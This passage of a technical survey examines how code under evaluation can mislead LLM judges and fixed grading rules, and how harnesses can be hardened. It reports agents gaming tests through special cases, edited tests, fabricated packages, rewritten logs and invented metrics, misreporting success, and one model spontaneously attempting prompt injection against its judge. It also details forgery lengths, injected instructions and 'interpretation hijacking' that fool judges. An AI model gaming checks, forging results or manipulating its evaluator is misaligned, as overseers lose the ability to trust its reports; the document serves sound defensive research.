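If C reaches a set threshold, the system prompts the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across the eight models tested.

This method would help a judge less when the program under evaluation can affect the result, because C measures the model's confidence in the code it wrote, not whether the output is genuine. In the running example, a judge could write a correct command to run the hidden tests, receive a false "10 passed", and believe the count because C is high.

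A second check helps only if it can avoid the fault in the first. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) changed the results that data-analysis agents received but left the original tables intact. In one task, for example, the tool attached the highest revenue to the wrong shop. False results lowered the agents' success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran them. When only the first result was false, attempting the task again helped, because later calls returned accurate data. When later results were also false, some agents checked their answer and still got it wrong. Similarly, if a judge reruns hidden tests in the same process as the submission, whatever corrupted the first run can also corrupt the second.

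## Success messages forged by the program under evaluation

The researchers in the previous section had to put themselves between an agent and its tools to feed it false results. A program under evaluation can do the same without special access, because it runs while the harness records the output. The test runner and the program print to the same stream, so the program can fake a pass just by printing a success message. In the running example, passing honestly means fixing two bugs, while faking a pass means printing the nine characters "10 passed". Faking a pass on a harder task takes no more effort, because the message stays the same length.

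### How a false "10 passed" becomes a verdict

Suppose the harness uses a fixed rule that accepts any log containing "10 passed". The submission prints that phrase when the runner loads it, and the runner later writes "8 passed, 2 failed". The rule accepts the submission despite the reported failures. A stricter rule could reject any log containing "failed", but it would miss a submission that also stops the runner from writing its summary.

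A language model judge reads both counts and can notice that they disagree, but the log allows more than one explanation. If the submission prints "10 passed" just before the process ends, that line comes last. The judge may then decide that the two failures came from an earlier attempt, which the author fixed, and pass the program. If the runner's summary is missing, nothing in the log contradicts the false count.

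Srivastava and He (2025) tried a similar trick on an AI data-analysis agent in an appendix to *MemoryGraft*, a paper mainly about planting false memories of past successes in an agent's long-term store. They told the agent to run a script and decide whether a system was ready for deployment. The script only printed the messages that the agent's software uses to mark success. They mention "interesting failure modes" but give no figures, so the experiment doesn't show how often the trick worked.

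Srivastava and He left the experiment out of their main results because it assumes an attacker who can run any script and control everything the agent sees. That is a lot to assume about an outsider attacking someone else's agent, but it is much closer to the normal situation of a program under evaluation.

### How much text a forgery needs

Fujiyama and Shamim measured how hard it is to fool fixed rules and language model judges with forgeries. In their security tests, the rule or judge had to decide whether a web server's reply proved that the server had a particular weakness. A forgery succeeded if it made the rule or judge confirm a weakness for which the original reply gave no evidence.

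They began with 147 replies that neither the rule nor any judge confirmed when unaltered. They then let an attacker add text from a fixed collection, up to a share α of the reply's length, and calculated

F(α) = (replies that some allowed text turns into a confirmation) / (all replies tested).

They repeated this for 13 values of α. The breakpoint is the smallest α at which F has covered half of its total rise.

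| Rule or judge | Breakpoint | Total rise in F |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that searches the reply for set phrases | 2% | 100 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 45 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 84 points |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 68 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 50% | 54 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 22 points |
| Three other judges | None | Under 3 points |

The rule broke when the attacker wrote 2% of the reply, while the five judges that broke at all did so at a median of 50%. In a reply of typical length, these shares are about 6 and 157 characters. After breaking, some judges were also fooled less often than the rule. The rule soon confirmed every forged reply past its breakpoint, while Qwen2.5 14B never confirmed more than about a fifth.

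The attacker in this test couldn't adapt its text to the judge. In a second test, Fujiyama and Shamim searched for a text that worked in each case and then shortened it as far as they could. They tried this on four judges and on six versions of a rule that checks whether a reply exposes sensitive data to someone who hasn't logged in. The flip rate below is the share of correctly declined cases in which the search found a working forgery:

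| Rule or judge | Cases | Flip rate | Median length of shortest forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for sensitive words | 161 | 88% | 3 characters |
| Searches for them as whole words | 160 | 88% | 3 |
| Requires a sensitive field name | 161 | 83% | 11 |
| Requires a field name and a real value | 161 | 83% | 15 |
| Looks for values shaped like passwords or keys | 34 | 18% | 22 |
| Same, but ignores common harmless formats | 55 | 49% | 22 |
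| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 75% | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 | 75% | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12 | 67% | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 12 | 67% | 79 |

Fooling the judges took 7 to 26 times as much text as fooling the rules that needed the least, but the search still fooled each judge in 8 or 9 of 12 cases. The fixed collection of texts had almost never fooled DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so a test with a fixed list of forgeries can make a judge look much safer than it is. With 12 cases per judge, if the observed flip rate is 67%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%, which is too imprecise to rank the judges.

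A model can also resist forgeries because it tends to reject findings in general. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 confirmed only 61% of the findings that the pipeline's own rules had labelled as real. Gemma 2 9B confirmed 97% of them but also accepted forgeries much more often.

The gap between rules and judges is smaller outside this one check. Fujiyama and Shamim also searched for the shortest forgery against 400 rules from the public scanner templates. The median was 29 bytes, within the judges' range of 20 to 79 characters. The shortest forgery in the whole comparison was two characters long and fooled a judge, Qwen2.5 14B. Their data therefore support the claim that shorter forgeries can fool simple text searches than can fool these judges, but they don't support it for every rule.

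All eight judges in the first test were open-weight models with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters. Nobody has measured the same curve for the large hosted models that a developer would probably use for difficult cases. The evidence was also narrow. It included no test logs, and 84% of the wider pool of replies came from one application.

### Why replacing the judge with a rule may not help

Replacing a language model judge with a fixed rule doesn't stop the program under evaluation from forging a success message. The program can print the text that the rule matches, such as "10 passed", and a rule that accepts the forgery once will accept it every time. Engineers often advise using a rule wherever one will do for other reasons, namely that it takes little compute, is easy to inspect, and gives consistent answers.

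A better rule may not help either if it is applied to the same text. The two versions that searched for sensitive words accepted 88% of replies after Fujiyama and Shamim added a sentence saying that the server had *not* returned a password, which an honest server might well send. The sentence did not affect the versions that looked for a field in structured data, but adding one false field produced the wrong result in 80% of cases. It also did not affect the two that looked for values shaped like passwords or keys, but they raised false alarms on 79% and 66% of unaltered replies. None of the six versions was both accurate on honest replies and hard to mislead with forged text.

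The same happens with test logs. A developer could require "10 passed" to appear on its own line, in the runner's exact format, followed by the elapsed time, but the submission can print all of that too. A rule is protected when it reads something the submission can't write or can't predict, which is the condition behind the reachability gate G.

Fujiyama and Shamim also tested the forgeries on a running system. They set up a local web server that sent five false replies, and fetched them with the pipeline's own software. The pipeline confirmed three as vulnerabilities, although none had disclosed any data. It would have shown them to an operator as "confirmed by observation". Findings that rest on a language model's opinion don't get this more trusted label, although they were harder to forge.

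Fujiyama and Shamim extend the warning to benchmarks that mark a task as solved when a certain string appears in the output. By their own definitions, the warning applies only if the program can know the string without doing the task, as it can with "All tests passed." In a capture-the-flag exercise, the string is a secret hidden inside the system that the agent has to break into, so an agent that prints it has usually done the work.

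### Fabricated metrics and rewritten logs

A program can forge much more than one line of output. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal et al., 2026) tested this on a benchmark in which AI agents build the systems used to develop other AI agents. The six tasks include training a language model from scratch and building software that serves a large model to many users. For each task, the agent gets several hours on powerful hardware, and its result is compared with a system built by people.

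The benchmark builds on Harbor, a widely used framework that runs the agent in a restricted container and then grades its work in a container with more privileges. The grader must run the agent's code, which gives that code a chance to interfere with the grading. To find weaknesses, Zhou and colleagues asked three models to propose ways of cheating and told a fourth, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, to carry them out. They counted an attack as successful if it earned a higher reward than the work deserved.

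They list 22 successful attacks on Harbor without a judge, covering all six tasks. Several forged the result or the record of the run:

| What the attack changed | What the evaluation then received |
|---|---|
| The captured output of a scoring run | Invented metrics that agreed with one another |
| The reward and error files from a failed run | A record of a normal, successful run |
| The logs kept for later review | An account of a run that followed the rules |
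| The behaviour of the test runner | A report of success after skipping the tests |
| The final reward file | A new score, written after grading had finished |

The invented metrics are a particular problem for a judge. One task scores a model on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and a judge checks whether that figure is plausible by comparing it with the model's score on another test. This can catch a careless forgery, but if the attacker invents both figures and makes them consistent, the judge can't tell from the comparison whether anyone measured them.

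Zhou and colleagues then added a language model judge, which followed a checklist and inspected every file the agent left behind. They list six attacks that still succeeded, one for each task. In the clearest example of a rewritten record, the agent had to train a model from scratch and used a hosted model to generate training data, which the rules forbade. It then replaced the evidence in its log, which Harbor had left writable, with a cover story, so the judge could inspect every file and still miss the violation.

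Another attack submitted a model almost identical to the one the agent had started with, along with an invented training history. All five attacks also tried to influence the judge in other ways, such as by planting innocent explanations or instructions in the files (covered in the next section), so they can't show how much the false history contributed by itself.

The two lists are selections of attacks that worked, so they don't give a success rate, with or without a judge. They show that adding a judge doesn't make a forgeable record trustworthy. A redesigned framework called Breakwater, described in a later section, caught every attack on both lists.

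### What models do without instructions to cheat

Zhou and colleagues told their attackers to cheat, so the attacks show what a capable agent can do, not how often an agent would try it. They also report that, in an informal run, an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke the rules without being asked to. It tested its work on models it wasn't allowed to use, but it didn't forge a result.

Other studies test agents on tasks that they can't complete honestly. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used programming problems whose visible tests contradicted the specification, so any program that passed them had cheated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the tests on 39 of 180 problems (22%), compared with 3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Each time, the model had written a special case into its program to satisfy the faulty test. In these runs, no model left a test edited or tampered with the harness.

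The real test runner passed these programs, so they didn't need to print a false success message. The log was accurate, but passing the tests didn't mean that a program met its specification. Knowing where the message came from would not help a judge, which would have to read the code or run tests that the agent hadn't seen.

Some models interfere with the check itself. Ghosh notes that the study that introduced these problems found models editing the tests, or redefining equality in the program so that a comparison succeeds when it shouldn't. The test runner then reports a pass that the submission manufactured, which is much closer to a forged result than a special case is.

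How often agents cheat depends heavily on their instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of agents working alone broke the rules to pass a faulty test, while 33% of agents in teams did so in the first round. The researchers traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Ghosh found that telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests cut its cheating on one set of 60 problems from 22 cases to one.

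Agents sometimes fabricate part of what a test depends on. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) gave agents software projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. Many agents wrote a fake package with the right name, and the tests passed. With a setup system called SetupX, this happened in all 16 runs that had no rule against it and in 15 of the 24 runs that had one. In another project, the agent invented a missing secret key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test to expect the matching value.

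These cases are relevant to judges because SetupX doesn't rely on test results alone. It uses one language model to look for faults in the finished setup and another to check whether those faults are real. Even so, Matter found that SetupX and a simpler system, Repo2Run, marked most of the fabricated setups as successful. Giving the agent a clear alternative to cheating seems to help. In a third system, which gave the agent both a direct rule and a way to stop and report the problem, neither of two models cheated in any of 16 runs.

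*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes the closest unprompted case to a forged tool result. When their tools failed or files were missing, some agents wrote a synthetic report instead of reporting the problem, then opened and analysed it as though it were real. The execution trace therefore contains a genuine tool call that returns the contents of a genuine file. A judge that reads only this call would see a source for the agent's answer. To learn that the agent invented the source, the judge has to find the earlier step that created the file.

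Agents can also wrongly claim success without forging anything. In one of the *SINGULARITY-BENCH* tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol built software for running other coding agents. Agents that had changed any files had to run a command to check their work before finishing, but the software didn't verify that the check had passed. When MiniMax M3 used the software, three of its five runs ended with a claim of success but scored zero. These claims may have been honest mistakes, since in one case the code failed on an input the agent had never tested.

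A capable judge can catch much of this behaviour when it has a reliable record of the run. Ghosh gave Sonnet 5.5 the full record of each run from the impossible problems, including a signed log that the agent couldn't edit. The judge identified all 55 cheats, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. Each also flagged five of 202 honest runs, but for things the agents had really done. The rules flagged only attempts to use the network. The judge flagged attempts to install a software package, and three cases in which an agent had adjusted its code to fit a test that was already faulty in an unaltered problem. These results are compatible with the advice against trusting judges over rules or rules over judges, because the tests measured different abilities. Here the judge had to recognise a special case in plain code, while the judges in the security tests had to resist text written to fool them.

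The judge also caught all 55 cheats when it read only the agents' final reports, because the agents admitted to the special case in every one. They had been asked directly to explain what they had changed. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus didn't mention the special case in any of their 52 cheats.

Ghosh used a script to rewrite a transcript stored on the agent's side, to see what happens when an agent can edit the record. One rewrite hid two tool calls from a simple keyword checker standing in for a judge, but the signed log still contained both. Sonnet 5.5 never edited its own transcript in 40 runs where it could have. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 9%, and the result covers only one model on one kind of task.

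## Instructions to the judge hidden in tool output

Besides forging a result, a program under evaluation can print instructions to the judge about what verdict to give. This kind of prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one text.

In the running example, the judge's prompt contains the developer's instructions, the rubric, the submitted code and the test log, one after another. A fixed rule that counts the word "failed" in the log treats every line as data, but a language model has no fixed boundary between data and instructions. Although training teaches it to give some parts of the prompt more weight than others, a sentence anywhere in the prompt can affect what it does next.

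Some instructions in tool output are legitimate, so having the model ignore all of them isn't a good solution. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way to train agents against prompt injection, gives the example of a message asking for a confirmation code from the user's inbox. A judge may likewise need to follow a test runner's advice to rerun a failing test with more detailed output.

The table compares a forgery with an injected instruction and with a subtler attack, the planted explanation:

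| Attack | In the running example | What it tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Forged success message | A line reporting that ten tests passed | What the judge believes about the result |
| Injected instruction | A sentence telling the judge to record a pass | What the judge takes its task to be |
| Planted explanation | A comment that makes stored test answers look innocent | How the judge interprets something it has found |

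An injected instruction can succeed without misleading the judge about any fact. The judge may correctly read "8 passed, 2 failed" and still record a pass because it followed an instruction in the log.

### How the text reaches the judge

A submission can print an instruction directly or put one in an error message. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that error messages often include the input that caused the error. Anyone who can send a program bad input can therefore get text into its log without special access. A submission has more control, because it can raise an error with any message. The judge has good reason to read that message, since it appears to explain why a test failed. A harness that shortens logs by keeping the lines that look like failures would probably keep it too.

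A judge that uses tools to investigate the work it is grading reads more of the author's text. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions for AI agents in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Even listing a folder's contents can therefore bring an injected instruction into the prompt.

### Attacks in the submitted answer

Most research on injecting judges has put the text in the answer being graded. Early attackers wrote the instructions by hand. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, published in 2024, as the first attack on judges to find the text by optimisation. It searches for a string of tokens that makes the following sum as small as possible:

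L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃

L₁ is small when the judge is likely to return the attacker's chosen verdict. L₂ is small when the attack works wherever the answer appears in the list of candidates. L₃ is small when the text reads naturally, which makes it harder to detect. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts.

In 2025, Maloyan and Namiot reported attacks on judges that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. Like JudgeDeceiver, these attacks put the attack text in the submitted answer, not in tool output.

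Benchmarks in use have the same weakness. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, two kinds of check in WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, paste the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the rubric ends and the answer begins. A single verdict decides the whole task, so an agent can pass it with one successful injection.

These results show that injected text can control a judge's verdict, but a model might give the same text less weight when it comes from a tool.

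### The same instruction through a tool and through chat

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested whether the effect of a malicious instruction on a model depends on where the instruction appears. They gave ten open-weight models 98 such instructions, each once in the user's message and once, with identical wording, in text from a tool. In 24 cases, that text was the tool's output. In the other 74, it was the tool's description, which tells a model what the tool does and how to call it.

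An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's values. Models followed instructions in the user's message much more often when they had tools to call. The success rate rose from 24.3% to 52.5% for models trained specifically to use tools, and from 54.0% to 77.7% for general models. Syed and Yasaei also ran the chat version with the same tools available, to separate this effect from trust in the channel.

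The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in the 24 output cases and in the main group of 50 description cases. The last column is calculated from the differences that Syed and Yasaei report:

| Where the tool version put the instruction | Models | Success through the tool | Success through chat, with tools available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Trained for tool use | 6.7% | about 26% |
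| Tool output | General | 16.7% | about 43% |
| Tool description | Trained for tool use | 53.3% | about 60% |
| Tool description | General | 46.0% | about 90% |

Both groups followed instructions in tool output much less often than the same instructions from a user. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. Comparing output with chat supports this better than comparing output with descriptions, because the output and description cases came from separate sets. The paper describes the payloads as the same, but some of the difference between output and descriptions may come from the cases themselves.

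The result is reassuring for a judge that reads logs, but the models in this test were using tools, not judging. An injection had to make them take an action the user hadn't asked for. A judge has to return a verdict anyway, so an injection only has to change the verdict. On the other hand, a judge usually has a system prompt and a rubric to keep it on task, and these models had no system prompt. The experiment can't show which difference matters more.

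The attacks were also fixed in advance, and the forgery tests in the previous section showed that a judge can resist a fixed set of texts but still be fooled when an attacker searches for one that works. Repeated attempts help an attacker too. If each had an independent 6.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about half the time.

The figures for tool descriptions matter when the judge is evaluating a tool. A judge that connects to the tool to try it out will read a description written by the tool's author. About a quarter of the attacks worked even when Syed and Yasaei presented the description as plain text for a tool that the model couldn't call.

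Brown and colleagues' experiment with misleading notes, described earlier, is one of the few to compare how text affects an actual judge when it is placed in different channels. The note had a stronger effect in the system prompt than in the agent's record. But it contained a claim about the work rather than a command, and neither version was in tool output.

### Instructions that look like part of the log

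Shah tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults. He wrote ten harmless log entries and 32 containing harmful commands, many of them presented as the recommended fix for an error. He ran each attack five times on each of eight models, for a total of 160 trials per model. The harness intercepted the commands, so none ran.

When the prompt allowed the agents to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the injected command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Llama was also one of the general models Syed and Yasaei tested, which followed only 16.7% of instructions in tool output on average. The rates may differ because Shah's commands fitted the agent's task. A debugging agent looks in logs for clues about how to fix a fault, and one model's stated reason for running a command was that "The resolution is documented in the logs". For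 a judge, the equivalent would be text that looks like guidance on how to interpret the test results.

Telling the agents to report their findings without making any fixes reduced the rate to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for the rest. A judge's developer can't fully copy this defence, because it works by ruling out the action the attacker wants, and a judge has to be able to return a pass.

A model can also resist an injected command and still be affected by it. Sonnet 4.6 never issued an injected command, but in 31 of the 160 trials it issued a different command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. It issued no dangerous commands in its 50 trials with harmless logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one entry as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part, and tried to run the rest. Similarly, a judge could refuse an instruction to pass a program and still be influenced by the text around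 it.

Shah classified commands using text patterns that nobody had checked against human judgement. This matters more for the count of other dangerous commands than for the injected commands, which had to match exactly.

Filters that scan text for injections missed nearly all of the 32 attack entries. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one but also flagged a harmless entry. All three detected the same injected text when Shah removed the surrounding log. He suggests that timestamps, log levels and service names make the text look like ordinary operational material.

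Nguyen and colleagues found similar problems across a wider range of tasks. Across the 19 models they tested, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to automated checks. The judge-scored rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. On a subset where 58.2% of attacks succeeded, about 44% still succeeded after a guard model was added to screen for unsafe text.

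The judge in that study read records containing the injected text, but the injections were written to instruct the agent, so the gap between 19.6% and 15.4% doesn't measure how often an attacker could control the judge. The two methods may have counted different things as a success.

### Explanations without a command

An attacker can mislead a judge without giving it any instructions. In tests of SINGULARITY-BENCH, where agents followed instructions to cheat, Zhou and colleagues found what they call "interpretation hijacking". The agent leaves the incriminating evidence in place but adds an innocent explanation to a file that the judge must read. The judge finds both and reaches the attacker's conclusion through its own reasoning.

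Zhou and colleagues name two attacks that worked this way. In one, the agent read the answers to a preliminary test and gave a false account of where its test files came from. In the other, the agent used a timing fault involving two clocks and gave a false explanation to hide it.

Suppose the submission in the running example recognises certain test inputs and returns stored answers. A judge that reads the code should be suspicious. But if a comment describes the stored answers as a way to speed up common requests, the judge may treat them as sensible engineering and pass a program that cheats, even though it read the code correctly and obeyed no instruction.

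A filter for injected commands would miss this comment because it isn't addressed to the judge, doesn't mention grading and contains no request. Honest programmers often write similar comments. A filter strict enough to remove this one would also remove explanations that the judge needs to understand unusual but legitimate code.

Warning the judge about injected instructions may not help either. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, the judge's system prompt describes logs, files and tool output as untrusted evidence and forbids the judge to follow instructions in them. *MemSecBench* concludes that embedded instructions "cannot redefine the judging task". That claim is too strong, since the warnings described earlier only partly protected judges. Even a judge that followed this warning perfectly could believe the comment about stored answers, because the comment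 offers an explanation and doesn't instruct the judge to do anything.

The judge has to test the explanation in order to reject it. It could check whether the stored inputs really are common requests, or run the program on similar inputs that aren't stored. A judge that looks only for signs of manipulation has no reason to run either test.

Zhou and colleagues list only successful attacks, so their results can't show how often such an explanation would change a verdict. *Gaming the Judge* offers related evidence from rewritten reasoning, some versions of which blamed invented website problems or redefined the task. However, that text was the agent's commentary on its own actions.

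### Attempts to influence real judges

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the model attempted a simple prompt injection against a language model judge without being told to. The model was working on coding tasks and knew that the judge would accept or reject its submissions. It attempted the injection after the judge had rejected its submissions several times, partly for valid reasons and partly because of a harness error. In its reasoning, the model identified the attempt as a prompt injection.

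Anthropic found fewer than ten such cases during early internal use, and its monitoring found none in the final model. It considers the injection very unlikely to fool most language models. The account doesn't include a success rate or specify whether the text reached the judge through a submitted answer or through tool output. The cases show that a model can try injection without an outside attacker. The harness error may have contributed by making it harder to pass honestly, so false rejections could give an agent more reason to attack the judge.

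In some of the attacks by Zhou and colleagues, code that the agent had planted in its submission ran during grading and either changed the judge's prompt or bypassed the judge. Text inserted into the prompt can appear as part of the developer's own instructions, so even a judge that ignores all instructions in tool output could follow it.

There is very little direct evidence about injections in tool output that a judge reads. Zhou and colleagues show that planted text and altered prompts can defeat a judge that inspects an agent's files, but they give no success rate. Syed and Yasaei, Shah, and Nguyen and colleagues report success rates from larger experiments, but for agents carrying out tasks. No published study appears to have put the same injected instruction in a submitted answer and in a test log and compared the effect on a judge's verdicts.

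Newer models may be more resistant to prompt injection than most of those in these experiments. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Both claims are about the models working as agents. Their resistance may also help them ignore an obvious command when they work as judges, but there is less reason to expect it to help against a plausible explanation in a code comment.

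## Designing the judge so that false output cannot decide the verdict

Warnings and stronger models make a judge harder to mislead, but neither guarantees that it will ignore false text. A builder can get firmer guarantees by controlling what the judge reads and what its verdict depends on. These measures also have drawbacks, usually extra computation, more rejected good work, or demands on a person's time.

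### Showing the judge only relevant evidence

Xu proposes least-privilege judging, in which the harness shows the judge, for each requirement, only the kind of evidence that can establish it. Whoever writes a requirement r also gives it an evidence type, ev(r), such as "visual" or "process". If v stands for the video's frames, τ for the execution trace, n for the narration and s for on-screen text, the judge receives

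π_ev(r)(v, τ, n, s),

where π keeps the evidence of the right type and drops the rest. To decide whether a woman drinks from her mug, the judge sees only the frames. To decide whether the agent wrote a plan before it generated the video, the judge sees only the trace.

Xu tested this in the simulated repair loop described earlier, which starts from 36 failed clips. The table shows the results for a planner that always generates a new clip after a rejection. A cost of 1 is the cost of generating one clip:

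| Judge | What it sees | Failed clips accepted before any repair | True pass rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Frames and log | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 8B | Frames only | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| 32B | Frames and log | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 32B | Frames and log, with the 8B checker's verdict | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 32B | Frames only | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.53 |

With the 8B judge, the planner used three times as many clips because it now replaced most of the bad ones instead of leaving them in place. It used about 1.3 clips per true success both before and after the change. With the 32B judge, that number rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. This judge accepts only 82% of good clips from the frames alone, so it probably sent some good replacements back for another attempt.

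Leaving out the log doesn't remove text inside the frames, such as a subtitle. Xu therefore used software to detect text in each frame and blurred what the software found. For failed clips with a false subtitle, blurring cut the 8B judge's acceptance rate from 50% to 14%, the same rate as with no subtitle. Xu also had the model describe the frames and then judge from the description. False accepts fell only to 28%, because the model read the subtitle while describing the frame, and acceptance of good clips fell from 97% to 77%.

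Some text is harder to separate from the evidence. If the generated scene contains a whiteboard with the plan written on it, blurring the whiteboard may also remove part of the scene that the judge needs.

Restricting the evidence had little effect on the judge's scores for requirements about the agent's process. Xu tested four such requirements on 70 clips each. The 8B judge scored 100% on three of them with or without the frames. On the fourth, whether the agent had planned before generating, it scored 93% with the frames and 89% without, a difference of about three clips.

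The method also depends on giving each requirement the right type. Xu suggests that the planner could do this when it breaks a request into a checklist. But if the planner belongs to the system under evaluation, it could label a visual requirement as a process requirement, and the judge would again rely on the log. The evaluation's designer should therefore assign the types.

Text that never enters the prompt cannot affect the verdict, even if nobody has measured how much the judge trusts logs. But least-privilege judging removes only irrelevant evidence. In the running example, the test log stays in the prompt because it is relevant to whether the program passed its tests, even though the program can write to it.

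### Moving the decisive value out of reach

An anchor is a value that decides the verdict and that the attacker can neither write nor predict. Some rules in the security-testing pipeline that Fujiyama and Shamim studied already relied on one: a random marker, a message to the tester's own server, or a value read back with a separate request.

Fujiyama and Shamim combined the pipeline's rules into a hardened policy. It confirms a finding if at least one anchored rule fires, or if at least two rules fire that read text the attacker can write. They later added a third verdict, "escalate", which sends the finding to a person:

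| Rules that fire | Hardened policy | Hardened policy with escalation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one anchored rule | Confirm | Confirm |
| No anchored rule, two or more writable ones | Confirm | Confirm |
| No anchored rule, one writable one | Decline | Escalate |
| None | Decline | Decline |

On 1,932 attacked cases, the original rules confirmed 97% and the hardened policy confirmed none. However, on 39 findings from real scans, the original rules confirmed all 39 and the hardened policy confirmed only seven (18%). Each of these findings had triggered only one rule, so if that rule wasn't anchored, nothing else corroborated the finding.

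Nobody knows how much the hardened policy reduced real sensitivity. The 39 findings were counted as real because the pipeline's own rules had confirmed them, so the original sensitivity was 100% by definition. Some of the 32 findings that the hardened policy declined may not have been real.

The 0% isn't a guarantee either. Only the anchored part of the policy offers the stronger protection, and the policy still accepts two writable rules in place of an anchor. An attacker who makes two of them fire gets a confirmation, though the attacks in this test evidently never did. Requiring several signals may not be enough. In another test, Fujiyama and Shamim attacked a rule that needed three conditions at once. Controlling one field of the reply satisfied the rule in 58% of cases, because the other conditions already held, and controlling three fields satisfied it every time.

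Many checks rely entirely on the server's reply. Of the 12,203 rules in the public scanner templates, 508 used a channel outside that reply, and only 158 of those used that channel alone.

### When the tested system is the attacker

These anchors fail when the tested server is hostile, because the scanner sends it the secrets. The server can copy the random marker into its reply, or contact the tester's server as though the attack had worked. It can also return a false value when the tester reads a value back, since the same server answers both requests.

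A program under evaluation is in the same position, so the harness has to hide the value that decides the verdict, such as the correct answer to a test, from the program and require output it can produce only by doing the task.

The harness should also check the effects of an agent's work using its own software, from outside the agent's environment. If the agent claims to have copied 200 rows, for example, the harness should query the database itself rather than rely on a query tool that the agent could have replaced.

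### Sending undecided cases to a person

With the "escalate" verdict, the policy missed none of the 39 findings and still confirmed none of the attacked cases. It sent 97% of the attacked cases to a person but none of the unaltered cases that showed no weakness.

Fujiyama and Shamim conclude that escalations occur only under attack. But by their own definition, the policy also escalates the 32 real-scan findings that it can't confirm. It therefore recovers its lost sensitivity by leaving 82% of the findings for a person to decide, even when nobody is attacking.

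An attacker can also add to that work. In this test, 97% of the attacked cases amounts to nearly 1,900 false alarms, mixed with 32 findings that might be real. A person who reads the same forged reply may make the same mistake as the rule, so Fujiyama and Shamim recommend sending each case with a further test that could settle it. They have designed a study of how analysts respond to such findings but haven't run it.

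A developer who uses a judge to train a model can't have a person check every doubtful program. Leaving those programs out of training is safer than counting them as passes, though it may remove some of the hardest cases.

### Evidence that someone else can check

A judge's claim is easier to trust if it comes with evidence that a simple program can check. The evidence depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence | How to check it |
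|---|---|---|
| A set of conditions can hold together | Values that satisfy them | Substitute the values into the conditions |
| A set of conditions cannot hold together | A proof of unsatisfiability | Run a proof checker that is separate from the solver |
| A program is wrong | An input on which it fails | Run the program on the input and check the result |

In the earlier solver example, the solver refuted the claim with x = 10, and anyone can confirm that 11 is greater than 10 without trusting the solver. A forged "sat" would come without working values. An "unsat" answer needs a proof, because no single set of values can show that none work. Neither check detects a mistake in translating the problem for the solver.

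In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to programming contests. Their judge, ARBITER, reads a problem and a submitted program and can run its own tests, but cannot see the official tests or a reference solution. It returns a verdict and an explanation. If it rejects the program for anything other than a failure to compile, it also supplies a short script that generates an input meant to break the program.

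A separate system that ARBITER can't access runs the script. It checks that the input is legal under the problem's rules, then compares the program's behaviour with a reference solution. If the program fails, the rejection is justified even if ARBITER's explanation is wrong. Three competitive programmers checked a sample of 400 explanations. Excluding programs that didn't compile, the inputs worked for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones.

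The method takes a lot of preparation. For a test set built from 39 contest problems, Deng and colleagues had experienced programmers write a program for each problem to check whether an input is legal. Six of the problems allowed several valid outputs, so they also needed their own output checkers.

Training the judge to supply evidence also took a carefully designed reward. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model learned to guess. It went from an average of 4.9 tool calls per attempt to less than one, while its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so guessing "faulty" paid well. In the final version, a correct rejection earns at most 1.00, most of it for evidence:

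| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correctly rejecting the program | 0.05 |
| Supplying a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Producing a legal input | 0.10 |
| Breaking the program with that input | 0.75 |
| Naming the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Training with this reward raised the share of faulty programs that ARBITER could break from 40.6% to 62.7%. Its verdict accuracy on the 39-problem set rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

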